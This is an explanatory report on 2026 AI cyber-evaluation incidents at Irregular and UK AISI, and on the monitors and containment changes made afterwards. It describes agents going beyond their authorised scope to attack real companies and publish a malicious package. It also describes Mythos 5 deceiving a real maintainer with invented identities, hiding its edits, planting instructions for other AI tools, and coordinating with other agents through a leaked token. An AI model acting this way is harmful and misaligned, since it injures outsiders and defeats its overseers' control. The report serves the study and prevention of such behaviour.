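A completed run is not evidence that the model can break into a company from outside, avoid detection or recover when a defender removes its access. It is also not evidence that the model would attack a network without being told to, because AISI directed Mythos Preview to carry out the attack.

An agent that fails on an undefended range might succeed against a defended network if that network lacks the obstacle that stopped the agent. The earlier checkpoint failed on the "Cooling Tower" range, but within weeks a later version of the same model completed it.

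### Ranges with defenders

In April, AISI concluded that ranges without defences would soon be so easy that they could not distinguish between the strongest models. It planned to add active monitoring, detection software on individual computers and real-time responses to attacks. In May, it said that it was developing active defences, but in July it reported that its ranges still lacked them. AISI compared an existing range with a new one in the exercise that led to the July 2026 incident on the live internet. As of early October, AISI's blog listed no posts with titles announcing results from a defended range.

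*AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on eight simulated company networks with 156 internal hosts. Unlike AISI's network, some of these networks have defensive software and honeypots, which are decoy computers meant to expose intruders. The agents triggered honeypots and left warning signs, but they also altered some attacks to get past the defences. GPT-5.5 completed 31.7% of the tasks inside these networks, and 46.3% with more specific hints. Comparing these figures with AISI's results would not show how much the defences mattered, because the networks, tasks and scoring all differ.

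To isolate the effect of defenders, evaluators have to run the same network with and without them. Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) did this in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, using AI agents as both attackers and defenders. On two networks, one with 6 hosts and one with 30, the attacker captured every flag when it was alone and none against the most effective defence. Defenders reduced the number of hosts the attacker took over from 16 to zero in a military exercise and by 45% in a simulated company, where the attacker also progressed about a third as fast.

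A weaker defender made much less difference. In the same simulated company, a smaller model noticed the attacker ten times faster than the stronger defender had, but it failed to change the stolen passwords and locked itself out. The attacker captured 11 of the 13 hosts, the same number as with no defender. Describing a test as "with defenders" is therefore too vague, and evaluators need to report which model defended the network and what it was able to do.

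The largest reductions may also overstate the value of detecting an attack. The defenders could repair weaknesses as well as respond to the intruder, and in one arrangement a single defender had full control of every machine. If that defender closes every route, the task becomes impossible, and a score of zero is weak evidence about the attacker's skill. On the 6-host and 30-host networks, each session ended after 60 minutes, so a defender could win by delaying the attacker. Most of the researchers work for security companies, one of which supplied the military and company exercises, so independent replication would be useful.

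Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that AI defenders will keep ranges difficult, because improvements in the underlying models help both sides. But this also makes an attacker's progress hard to track. If both sides improve equally, the attacker's score may stay at, say, 30% even as it becomes able to defeat last year's defences. To measure that progress, evaluators would have to keep an older defender and test new attackers against it, alongside any test with the latest model on each side.

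## Irregular's capture-the-flag tests, connected to the internet by mistake

An attack on a simulated network is harmless only if the agent cannot reach anything outside that network. In 2026, models from at least three companies broke into real systems during capture-the-flag tests run with Irregular, a security company that tests unreleased models for AI developers. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were told they had no internet access, but the test machines were online.

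Anthropic published the first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), on 30 July. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) described a break-in by one of its models. Three days later, Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that a Meta model had also compromised an outside organisation. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* lists Meta's Muse Spark among the models involved in similar incidents. Irregular gave its own explanation in August, and Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

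### The intended perimeter and the actual one

| Part of the perimeter | Intended | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | None | Direct from some machines, indirect through others |
| Target | A fictional company inside the test network | The fictional company and, in one test, a real one with almost the same name |
| Where to look for the flag | Inside the test network | Anywhere, since Anthropic's prompts set no limit |
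| Option to give up | A command that ends the task | In one test, the command did not work |

The open internet connection let the agents reach real companies, and nobody had planned to measure whether they would attack them. The evaluators had never authorised such attacks, but the agents had no instruction that real companies were out of scope.

### What four Claude models met and concluded

Anthropic has identified four incidents across seven runs, each lasting roughly 10 to 34 hours. The models had their usual safety training but ran without the cyber classifiers that Anthropic applies to released models.

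The earliest incident, in January, involved a preliminary version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally gave its target the same network address as another machine, which made the target unreachable and the task impossible. It recognised this and tried to end the task, but a fault in Anthropic's harness stopped the command from working. It tried to give up seven more times. In between, it got onto the internet and broke into a third party's machine, which it mistook for part of the exercise. It collected passwords, changed the system's settings and read one person's private information before it ran out of tokens.

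Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model attacked the intended target for about 1,800 actions without finding the flag. It then looked for anything else belonging to the fictional company and found a real company with a nearly identical name. It recognised that this company was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise. It downloaded user records, deleted an account, and stopped when the site no longer responded. Three other runs of the same test led to attacks on the same real company.

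Claude Mythos 5 found a document in its exercise that told a fictional company's employees to install a software package. The package did not exist on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Using credentials from the exercise that in fact gave it internet access, the model published a malicious package under that name. The package was available for less than an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security vendors that check new packages for malware. One of them exposed its credentials, and the model used them to enter the vendor's database. The model repeatedly described the internet it was using as simulated.

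Anthropic thinks it's plausible that publishing the package was the intended solution, but isn't sure. If it was, the exercise needed an imitation registry where the agent could publish without affecting anyone.

An internal research model worked on its exercise as intended until the target machine, which was set to run for only 24 hours, shut down. While looking for the target, the model reached the internet. It ran checks and concluded that it was inside a complete replica of the internet. It assumed nearby machines were other contestants' targets, tried to enter several and broke into one. Later it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped the attack.

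In three of the four incidents, the agent looked elsewhere only after it had lost its target or failed to make progress. The exception was Mythos 5, which decided on its plan within the first 70 of about 1,900 actions. The incidents are a poor basis for ranking the models because the agents faced different circumstances, and Anthropic cautions that they were not a controlled comparison. The research model was the only one to stop because it had recognised a real company, but it was also the only one that lost its target when a timer ran out. Opus 4.7 came across a company whose name matched its instructions.

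### How the connection went unaccounted for

Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular, and says that neither company knew about it until the review in July. The companies have not explained what each had assumed. Part of the difficulty is that Anthropic described the environment to the model in its prompt, but Irregular built it. If the two companies do not compare their assumptions, each can believe that the other has dealt with the network, and neither accounts for the connection. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular promises a clearer process for agreeing with customers on each test's setup and documenting it.

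Testing for internet access would have exposed the error, whatever the two companies had assumed. In the Opus 4.7 test, the agent's own container had direct internet access, and one attempt to contact an outside server should have revealed it. In the other three cases, a check from the starting container alone could have found no connection. Mythos 5 needed credentials it found during the exercise to get online. The research model and the early version of Opus 4.6 went through the machines they were attacking, which were online even though the models reached them through a gateway. Evaluators would therefore have to repeat the check from every machine the agent might take over, using every credential it might find.

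The name collision had a separate cause. Irregular usually checks that a fictional company's name does not belong to a real company or website, but the initial check missed this domain, which was not widely known. Even a thorough check can go out of date, because anyone can register a matching domain the next day. Irregular now recommends checking names again before each run.

Closing the internet connection would have protected outsiders even with the matching name, while a safer name alone would have protected only one company. But even without a connection, an agent that remembered the real company from its training might still have found the exercise confusing.

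The prompts also left the limits of the exercise unclear. According to Irregular, the agent's instructions gave the target's name and internal addresses. Anthropic says that its prompts did not state which systems were in scope or restrict where the model could look for the flag. Both accounts can be true, because telling an agent where the target is does not forbid it to search elsewhere. The missing restriction would have mattered less on a closed network, where the agent could not have gone far, but nobody had tested the claim that the network was closed.

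The claim also affected how the agents interpreted what they found. Security exercises often include realistic company websites and documents, so a convincing website is not clear evidence that a company is real. An agent that believes it has no internet access has more reason to treat such a website as part of the exercise. Anthropic thinks the models might have behaved differently if the prompt had told them they were online.

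### Effects on the test results

The open connection may also have changed scores in runs without a break-in, if agents used it to look up documentation or download tools. In the seven known runs, the agents spent time and tokens on systems that could not contain the flag, which would have lowered their chances of finding it. The net effect on a model's average score is hard to predict. The seven runs are too few to matter much in a set of thousands, but harmless uses of the connection could have been more common.

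The four attacks on the real company may not have been independent, because agents in separate runs seem to have left traces that others could find. On the company's site, Opus 4.7 found user accounts with names such as "ctf@example.com" ("ctf" stands for "capture the flag"). Anthropic suspects that other AI agents created them. Such an account could make a real site look like part of the exercise. Near the end of its run, Opus 4.7 reasoned that the exercise's creator had added one of the users to the database to serve as the flag.

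Several developers used the same faulty environment. Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular notified OpenAI two days later. In OpenAI's case, too, the name of a fictional target matched a real domain, and the model exploited a basic weakness in the website and used credentials it found there. When several developers rely on one evaluator, a mistake in its environment can affect all their results, so agreement between those results is weak evidence that the test was sound.

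### One scenario or several

Irregular traces the issue to a single evaluation scenario and says that all later public disclosures refer to the problem a customer first reported on 30 July. The scenario tested whether a model could help a malicious employee of a medium-sized company get into a production database. In a handful of runs, models attacked the real domain that shared the fictional company's name. In one run, a model moved on to another site with a similar name and found credentials somebody had posted publicly.

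Anthropic's July report describes three incidents, each in a different fictional scenario, and its September report describes a fourth, in another challenge within the same environment. Only the Opus 4.7 incident clearly involved the matching name. Mythos 5 reached its victims through a package registry, and the research model found its victim among its target's network neighbours.

The two accounts are easier to reconcile if Irregular's statement covers only the name collision. OpenAI's disclosure fits that explanation, and Irregular says it will focus mainly on that incident. But Irregular also writes that most of the issues it found were due to controls on internet access, which is a broader problem than one badly chosen name. If the fault had been confined to one scenario, disabling that scenario would have fixed it. Anthropic's account implies that every scenario with the same network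 setup needed checking, including those where no agent had yet caused a problem.

CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* attributes the attacks on the matching domain to Mythos, whereas Anthropic attributes them to Opus 4.7. The article's headline also calls the incidents escapes, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Irregular all say the connection was already open, so these runs are not evidence that a model can break out of a closed sandbox.

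### How Anthropic found the runs

When Anthropic published its first report, it had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic began its own review on 23 July, only after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations the day the review began and identified three incidents the next day. The evidence had been in the records for weeks or months, but until then Anthropic had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts.

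The July review covered 141,006 runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have obtained internet access. To disclose the incidents quickly, Anthropic relied on a search by AI agents, which missed a set of transcripts from other runs with internet access. Anthropic found these transcripts, which included the January incident, in August while collecting material for METR. This repeated the original mistake, because the review's coverage depended on an incomplete list of the environments that were online.

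Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts without first deciding which environments were open to the internet. The transcripts included training records and many evaluations unrelated to security. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, for signs of internet access such as public network addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

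This is much stronger evidence than the first review provided, but four known incidents are a small test of a search method. A method with an independent 50% chance of catching each such incident would still catch all four about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). Anthropic's conclusion also covers only incidents at least as severe as these four, so less serious ones may exist.

### Why ordinary monitors have trouble

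Irregular points out that a security test naturally fills its logs with suspicious activity. A monitor that looks for attacks will flag most of what the agents are supposed to do. When Anthropic applied its own classifiers to the transcripts of the first three incidents, they triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described an attack exercise. When they judged only the models' actions, each classifier flagged more than 40% of the turns in each transcript, including many from before the model reached the internet. Using these classifiers to block activity would have stopped the tests along with the incidents.

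The opposite error is also possible. Another Anthropic monitor checks completed transcripts for sabotage and unusually reckless actions. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it judged from the model's written reasoning that the environment was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. It would have caught the research model, but probably only because that model had identified the harm and written about it.

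Detection is easier for a monitor that follows network traffic, because in a test meant to be offline, any contact with an outside address is a fault, whether or not it looks like an attack. Anthropic has since built a classifier that watches for unexpected internet access and for attempts to probe or leave a test environment. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

### The number of runs needed to see a rare event

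Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. Anthropic's first review found six affected runs among 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. The two figures are compatible, but they may cover different kinds of tests.

If each run has a probability *p* of producing an incident, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing at least one in *n* runs is

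1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

When *p* is exactly 1 in 10,000, the chances are as follows:

| Number of runs | Chance of at least one incident |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 5,000 | 39% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 95% |

Irregular typically runs at least thousands of simulations before a model's release and reports within 48 to 72 hours. At this incident rate, a set of 5,000 simulations would usually contain no incident, and a lower rate would require more runs to observe one.

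Someone also has to notice the incident. If evaluators read a random 10% of the transcripts, they need about 300,000 runs for a 95% chance of reading at least one that contains an incident. If they notice only 80% of the incidents in the transcripts they read, they need about 374,000 runs for the same chance of noticing at least one.

The calculation treats all runs alike, but four of Anthropic's seven came from a single test. Suppose an evaluator runs ten scenarios equally often. One contains a matching name and leads to an incident in 1 of every 1,000 runs, while the other nine never do. The average is again 1 in 10,000. About 3,000 runs of the faulty scenario would give a 95% chance of an incident, but a million runs of the others would produce none. A large total is therefore reassuring only if it includes enough runs of each scenario.

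In August, METR (2026) announced that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence that agents had hacked third parties. How much this result rules out depends on the number of runs and how reliably the scan detects incidents. If a perfect scan finds no incidents in *n* independent runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on the incident rate is about 3/*n*, so 3,000 clean runs are still compatible with a rate of 1 in 1,000.

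Evaluators can find the cause of a rare incident before it happens. An agent may attack an outside company only once in 10,000 runs, but the open connection that makes the attack possible can be present in every run. Testing the connections for a few minutes before the first run can therefore reveal more than reading tens of thousands of transcripts.

### Whether the case shows anything about the models

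Irregular does not believe the name-collision incident reveals anything notable about the capabilities or behaviour of a particular model. The real website lacked several common protections, so most leading models could easily have exploited it.

This is a good argument about capability. Anthropic also describes the techniques in its first three incidents as basic, and breaking into a poorly protected website does not distinguish one leading model from another. The argument is weaker for behaviour. Irregular says the great majority of runs stayed inside the simulation, so attacks on the site were rare even though many agents were capable of them. Whether an agent attacked must have depended on what it encountered or decided. Anthropic now blames biased reasoning and recklessness in its models as well as the faulty setup, based partly on replays of the transcripts.

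Critics have focused on Irregular's own responsibility. Matthew Mittelsteadt, a security expert at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Semafor that keeping models off the internet during a test is a matter of "basic control measures". Matt Fredrikson, who heads the testing company Gray Swan, was more sympathetic, suggesting that an evaluator could follow every existing best practice and still need new ones.

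Mittelsteadt's criticism fits these incidents better, since a simple, known precaution would have prevented them. Fredrikson's point applies more to the Hugging Face attack, in which the models escaped a closed environment by exploiting an unknown vulnerability. Irregular accepts part of the criticism. It attributes the matching name to "human oversight" and thinks better use of existing safeguards could prevent most incidents of this kind, although perhaps not with stronger models.

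Irregular also argues that tests sometimes need controlled internet access, because real attackers use the internet and a closed test may underestimate what they could do with a model. That is a reason to design some tests with access, but it does not justify access in tests whose prompts say there is none. In those tests, the connection adds danger without giving the evaluators a result they can interpret. According to a person who spoke to Semafor, Irregular has cut off all internet access for the models it tests and will not restore it until it has a new process for containing them.

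### New requirements for outside evaluators

Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models after the incidents. It resumed them with a set of practices that it describes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It has asked every organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to these practices, and says it follows them internally. It admits that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

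By default, the sandbox may now connect only to the service that runs the model, and the keys for that service must stay outside the sandbox. Evaluators must verify this before every evaluation. They should also let the model under test look for weaknesses in the sandbox beforehand, by studying its configuration and then trying to escape under close supervision. This trial should run without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic will work with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope.

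Evaluators must also confirm that each task can be solved, because agents that cannot complete a task often look for other ways to do so. A check before the run would not have been enough in two of the four incidents. The research model's target shut down after 24 hours, and the early version of Opus 4.6 disabled its own target. For runs this long, evaluators also need to check during the run that the target still works.

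Prompts must state the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries as instructions. Anthropic's example is to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If somebody misconfigures the network, the second sentence becomes false, and an agent that finds itself online has to guess what the evaluators wanted. The instruction would still apply, so the result is easier to interpret: an agent that goes online has disregarded a stated limit.

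The last requirement is continuous monitoring of the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. The monitor must be given the scope of the exercise. If a run goes beyond that scope, the monitor should alert a person and end the run.

OpenAI announced a review of its arrangements for outside testing, including how it agrees on scope, handles requests for internet access and decides when a test must stop. Irregular is expanding its manual review of agents' actions and has set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment.

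### The independent review

Nearly all the detailed evidence comes from companies whose own models or tests were involved, and some of their accounts have already changed. In September, for example, Anthropic corrected its statements about how long the malicious package had been available and how many systems the research model had entered.

Anthropic has engaged METR to investigate all four incidents. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended. It gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, in October Anthropic also gave six METR employees access to its internal systems and allowed METR to publish assessments of incidents without prior approval, subject to limited redactions.

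According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR thinks an investigation of this kind should establish which models were involved, what safeguards were active and how each agent's reasoning developed. METR thinks it should also examine whether the agent would have gone further in other circumstances, and whether the behaviour can be traced to particular parts of its training.

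METR does not appear to have published its findings by early November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that METR's 5 November report on Anthropic, which covers the company's use of AI in its research, is separate from the investigation. Irregular's promised white paper on safer testing does not appear to be out either. The disagreement over whether the incidents came from one scenario or several is therefore unresolved, and it is still unclear what each company believed about the network.

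## UK AISI's cyber range, with internet access granted on purpose

AISI connected its agents to the internet deliberately, whereas Irregular's test machines were online by mistake. From 25 to 28 July 2026, AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare an existing cyber range with a new one. In 10 of those runs, agents took actions on the live internet that AISI had not authorised, some of them against real people. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes what happened, and a longer technical report accompanies it.

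### What the agents could reach and what AISI had authorised

*UK Cyber Test*, Gooding's article for the security company Socket, describes the two ranges as versions of one called "Doing Life". According to OpenAI, the agents had to take over three connected simulated environments and retrieve a final flag. They worked without human help in virtual machines running Kali Linux, an operating system with built-in security-testing tools. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the models' full ability.

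In the prompt, AISI identified the simulated networks the agents could attack and named several systems that were off limits. It did not tell them what they could do on the internet, although it wanted them to download tools and attack nothing outside the range.

The virtual machines gave strong host isolation, and no agent tried to break out of them, but there was almost no network isolation.

AISI knew about the internet connection and had judged its risks acceptable for earlier models. But it had not anticipated that agents would use the connection to act against real people, and it admits that it did not revisit its judgement quickly enough as models improved.

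### The argument for an open connection

AISI runs these tests to find out the most a model could do for an attacker. Human attackers can go online to download programs or read about unfamiliar software. If an agent fails in a sealed range because it can't get a common tool, the evaluators will record a weakness it wouldn't have in real use. A developer or government that relied on the result might release a dangerous model with too few safeguards. Irregular makes the same case for allowing controlled access in some tests.

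The most serious drawback of open internet access is the risk to outsiders who never agreed to take part. Access also makes results harder to interpret, because the internet changes between runs and agents can leave things there for one another. It can also lower an agent's score if the agent spends hours on a website unrelated to the task.

AISI's practical reason for granting internet access was to let agents download tools, which doesn't require an open connection. Evaluators could copy common tools into the range or let agents fetch files from a short list of sites. METR's Hawk platform can limit many outgoing requests to those that fetch information. Such a limit would have made it much harder for AISI's agents to create accounts, send messages or propose changes to other people's software. But an agent may need a tool that nobody thought to include, so a filtered range could still underestimate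 the agent's abilities.

The more general reason for granting internet access is to let the agent work as a human attacker would, but this supports wider access only up to a point. Real attackers deceive software developers and tamper with public projects. An evaluator cannot let an agent do this to real people, even to make the test more realistic, and so can observe these parts of an attack only in a simulation, with simulated developers and a copy of the public site.

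Evaluators could measure how much internet access matters by running the same range with no access, filtered access and open access. If an agent succeeded in 20% of sealed runs, 33% of filtered runs and 35% of open runs, most of the benefit would come from the tools available through the filtered connection, and opening it fully would add risk for little gain. AISI's July exercise varied the range but gave the agents internet access throughout, so it could not measure the effect of access.

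Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI on his blog, was most surprised that AISI had run the agents without network sandboxing. With the classifiers also disabled, he found the attacks "entirely unsurprising". AISI replies in effect that its configuration was common practice and that the severity of the behaviour was new. Both can be right, because an agent instructed to attack computers was always likely to try some outside ones, and AISI had never before seen a model try to deceive real people during a test.

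### The attack on an open-source project

The most serious run lasted 34.5 hours. According to Gooding, Mythos 5 searched the public internet for words associated with the fictional range. Coincidental matches led it to a real open-source project and two developers unconnected to the test. The agent concluded that a computer inside the range would download and run the project's software, and that it could therefore get into the simulated network by making a malicious change to the project.

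The agent submitted a bug fix that hid malicious code, then used invented identities to press one of the project's maintainers to accept it. It also left hidden instructions for other people's AI coding tools. A suspicious member of the public tested the code in an isolated container and posted a warning. In response, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless and used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer. The maintainer rejected the change.

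The project had no link to the range, so even a successful attack on it would not have brought the agent closer to the flag. Because the agent spent a long time acting on a false belief, the run is less informative about its hacking skill than about its propensity to deceive, which nobody had told it to do. The run also shows a difficulty with fictional settings on an open network. Irregular's problem was a company name that matched a real domain, which a check could have caught. But AISI's agent searched for themes and keywords, and no evaluator can ensure that none of the words in a scenario appear on the internet.

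AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though some actions had limited effects outside the test. In another run, for example, code that Mythos 5 had uploaded ran in at least 53 containers operated by GitHub, but AISI found no sign that this compromised GitHub's underlying systems. AISI also acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented a worse outcome.

### Nine of 43 runs and one of 35

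AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions, meaning distinct actions beyond the scope of the test. Seventeen came from Mythos 5 and two from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. The actions occurred in 10 runs, so the other nine must have been Mythos 5 runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 2 |
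| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 19 |

The runs were not independent, so calculations that assume independence make the evidence look stronger than it is. Under that assumption, the 95% Wilson interval is 11% to 35% for Mythos 5 and 0.5% to 15% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If both models had the same true rate, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time.

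The number of actions is even less suitable as a rate. AISI says the 19 cases were not separate incidents and came mainly from "a single sustained line of activity" by Mythos 5. Each of the nine affected Mythos 5 runs contributed at least one action, so no single run can account for more than nine of the model's 17 actions. If most of the 19 actions belonged to one line of activity, it must have spanned more than one run.

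Agents could continue one another's work because they all had access to the same public sites. In one run, Mythos 5 published a token that gave access to a GitHub account. Agents in other runs found the token and took control of the account. They used a shared project as a message board to leave instructions for one another. One agent offered to collaborate with others working on the same challenge.

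This contamination also spread between models. One of GPT-5.6 Sol's two unsanctioned actions involved a token that another developer's agent, presumably Mythos 5, had left in public. The token would not have been there if AISI had tested GPT-5.6 Sol alone. In the other action, the model made a server in its own environment reachable from the internet. This did not require the token, so the run might have counted as affected without it, but the 2.9% figure still comes from testing GPT-5.6 Sol alongside Mythos 5.

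### How contamination distorts a rate

Contamination makes a rate less precise. If every pair of Mythos 5's 43 runs had a correlation of 0.1, the variance of the measured rate would be 1 + 42 × 0.1 = 5.2 times as large as for independent runs. The 43 runs would then provide about as much information as eight independent ones, and the standard error of the 20.9% would rise from about six percentage points to about 14. Nobody has published an estimate of the real correlation.

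It can also bias the rate. Let *a* be the chance that an agent oversteps without any influence from other runs, *e* the share of runs in which it finds something another agent left, and *b* the chance that such a find leads it to overstep when it otherwise would not have. The expected share of affected runs is

*a* + *e*(1 − *a*)*b*.

Suppose that *a* is 5%, half of the runs find leftovers, and *b* is one in three. The expected share is then 20.8%, almost exactly what AISI observed for Mythos 5. An *a* of 21% with no influence between runs would fit just as well. In the first case, the model seldom oversteps unless it finds what other agents left behind. In the second, it oversteps by itself in about one run in five. To distinguish between these cases, evaluators need to know when each run started and what leftovers it found.

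Contamination can also affect capability scores, because an agent that finds another agent's notes about the range may get further than it would have alone. Since AISI was comparing two ranges, shared notes could also have made one of them look easier than it was.

Evaluators could avoid the problem by running agents one at a time and deleting all leftovers between runs, but if every run lasted 34.5 hours, 122 runs would take almost six months. Giving each run its own imitation of the public sites would be faster, but someone would have to build the imitations. An easier, partial remedy is to separately analyse the runs that started before any agent had left anything behind.

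The shares have other weaknesses. AISI stopped all the runs on 28 July, so any that it cut short might have overstepped later. Some runs had a faulty prompt, and a model that received it more often would look worse. AISI used automated scans and expert reading to search 212,840 messages, an average of about 1,700 per run, but it may still have missed some of the actions.

### Weighing the contributing causes

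All the agents had internet access without stated rules, and none had a live monitor that could block individual actions. Yet AISI found no unsanctioned action in 112 of the 122 runs. These conditions made unsanctioned actions possible, but they don't explain why only some runs had them.

AISI thinks the difficulty of the task was one contributing cause, because near-impossible tasks push models towards more "creative" and more transgressive solutions. This fits the incidents at Irregular, where agents usually looked outside the exercise after losing their target or failing to make progress. Agents also spend longer on hard tasks and reach more dead ends, which gives them more opportunity to consider other routes. But AISI wanted to measure how models handle difficult tasks, and an easier range would have been less useful for testing the strongest models.

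In a number of runs, the instructions mistakenly implied that no solution existed within the scope. Gooding adds that in the two most serious Mythos 5 runs, the prompt put the intended point of entry out of scope. An agent that obeyed could not take the intended route, but it could still have stopped and reported that the task was impossible. The runs therefore provide evidence about propensity, but only in agents whose instructions conflict with their goal.

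Both of the worst runs had the error in their prompt, which is some evidence that the error caused the most serious behaviour. The strength of that evidence depends on how common the error was. If half of Mythos 5's runs had it and it made no difference, there would still be a 25% chance that both of the worst runs had it (0.5²). If only one run in ten had it, the chance would be 1%. AISI's post does not include the proportion of runs with the error.

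AISI also found that in some runs, agents acted the same way even though they had the instructions needed to solve the task as intended. The faulty prompt was therefore not necessary for agents to overstep, but it may have made overstepping more frequent or more severe. AISI could estimate this effect by comparing the share of runs in which agents overstepped with and without the error.

The third cause was that AISI had not told the agents to avoid attacking outsiders over the internet or manipulating people. It had not been clear that models with alignment training (training to behave as their developers intend) needed such instructions. The omission weakens any claim that the agents knowingly disobeyed. It is less of an excuse for the false identities, since a human security tester would not need a written rule against deceiving a stranger into installing malware, although a human tester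 would normally know that the stranger was real.

AISI can't be certain when the agents understood that they were acting on the real world. If they took the maintainer for a character in the exercise, the deception is weaker evidence of how they would treat people they knew to be real. AISI's method for keeping long runs going may have reinforced the mistake. Because a model can only work with a limited amount of text at once, the harness regularly replaces the older record with a summary, a process called compaction. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) explain in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* that the summary in the most serious run described real people and systems with words such as "persona" and "sim". The agent could later read a guess in the summary as an established fact. The agent had written this part of its environment itself, so evaluators who listed only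 the starting files would have missed it.

The fourth cause, a lack of live monitoring, explains why an agent could continue to overstep, but not why it started. The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, and AISI discovered them on 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected traffic through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and contained the incident about an hour after discovering it. The delay was in detection, which might have taken longer if the agent had not used Tor. Earlier detection could have reduced the number of affected runs, because AISI could have removed the token and messages before other agents found them.

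According to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents*, the technical report also lists the disabled safeguards among five possible factors. The classifiers might have blocked some of the attacks on outsiders but, as in Irregular's exercises, they might also have stopped the test.

Each of these causes is plausible, but the evaluation did not vary them one at a time, so it can't show how much each contributed. AISI later reproduced the situation in a full simulation, where it could change the information available to the model without risk to outsiders.

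### AISI's changes to network controls and monitoring

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident and announced three changes:

- Its cyber ranges would get fine-grained network controls, which it already used in all its other evaluations. Evaluators would have to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default.
- Monitors would watch evaluations as they ran and flag or block actions outside the scope.
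- Evaluators would assume that a capable model may try to exceed its remit, and limit in advance what it could do. They would also check that each task was correctly specified and solvable by the intended route.

Two months later, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported that the institute had made all three changes and could resume most of its evaluations. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's authority on computer security, had supported the work. AISI described these changes as only the first phase.

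*Cyber-Capable AI Agents*, a July 2026 paper based on the earlier incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, had reached similar conclusions. It treats the evaluation environment as "part of the threat model", so evaluators have to consider it a possible source of harm. The paper recommends that they record the permitted targets, restrict the agent's credentials and tools to those targets, and give the operator a way to stop the run. In AISI's evaluation, the prompt listed the permitted targets, but nothing restricted the agents' tools to them.

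The new controls also change the conditions under which AISI measures capability. AISI says internet access had been standard in its cyber testing, so a model tested through a filter may score lower than an equally capable model tested earlier on an open connection. To track progress across the change, AISI would need to retest some older models under the new controls.

### A later range with no planted route

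In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from the institute's hardest range so far, again with the models' cyber safeguards disabled. The range has stronger security controls than "The Last Ones", including automated protection on individual computers, but still no people or AI agents respond to the attack. Both Astra models solved the range in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

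AISI did not plant any route to the goal in this network, which makes the range more realistic but makes it harder to confirm in advance that the task is possible. An unsolvable task is one of the conditions AISI associates with overstepping, so a range without a known solution depends more on network controls and monitoring.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the range also had a misconfigured router, which let the models reach protected internal services directly. The designers had intended them to take over the computers on the network's edge first. The results are therefore weaker evidence that the models could have completed the attack from the intended starting point. Like the open connection at Irregular, the router was part of the perimeter that nobody had accounted for, but this time the fault affected only the measurement.

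### Independent review

Most of the public evidence comes from AISI, which designed and then investigated the evaluation, and from the models' developers. Scientific American reports that AISI declined its interview requests. In October, AISI published Järviniemi and colleagues' alignment investigation of the most serious run. The investigators discussed their findings closely with Anthropic, which published its own analysis.

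AISI said in August that it intended to have METR conduct an independent review and was still agreeing on its scope. Järviniemi and colleagues later reported that AISI was giving METR the transcripts and other relevant access for the review. With the full records, METR could establish which agents had found what other agents had left behind and which had received the faulty prompt. It could then check how much of the 9 in 43 was due to Mythos 5 itself.

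## Experiments that changed the evidence, the stated scope and the option to stop

Each agent in the Irregular and AISI incidents faced one combination of evidence, instructions and options, so the records alone can't show which of these led to its behavior. In September 2026, Anthropic published experiments that resumed recorded runs from the Irregular incidents with one thing changed at a time. Anthropic and AISI have also placed forbidden targets inside full simulations, where an attack hurts nobody.

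### How resampling works

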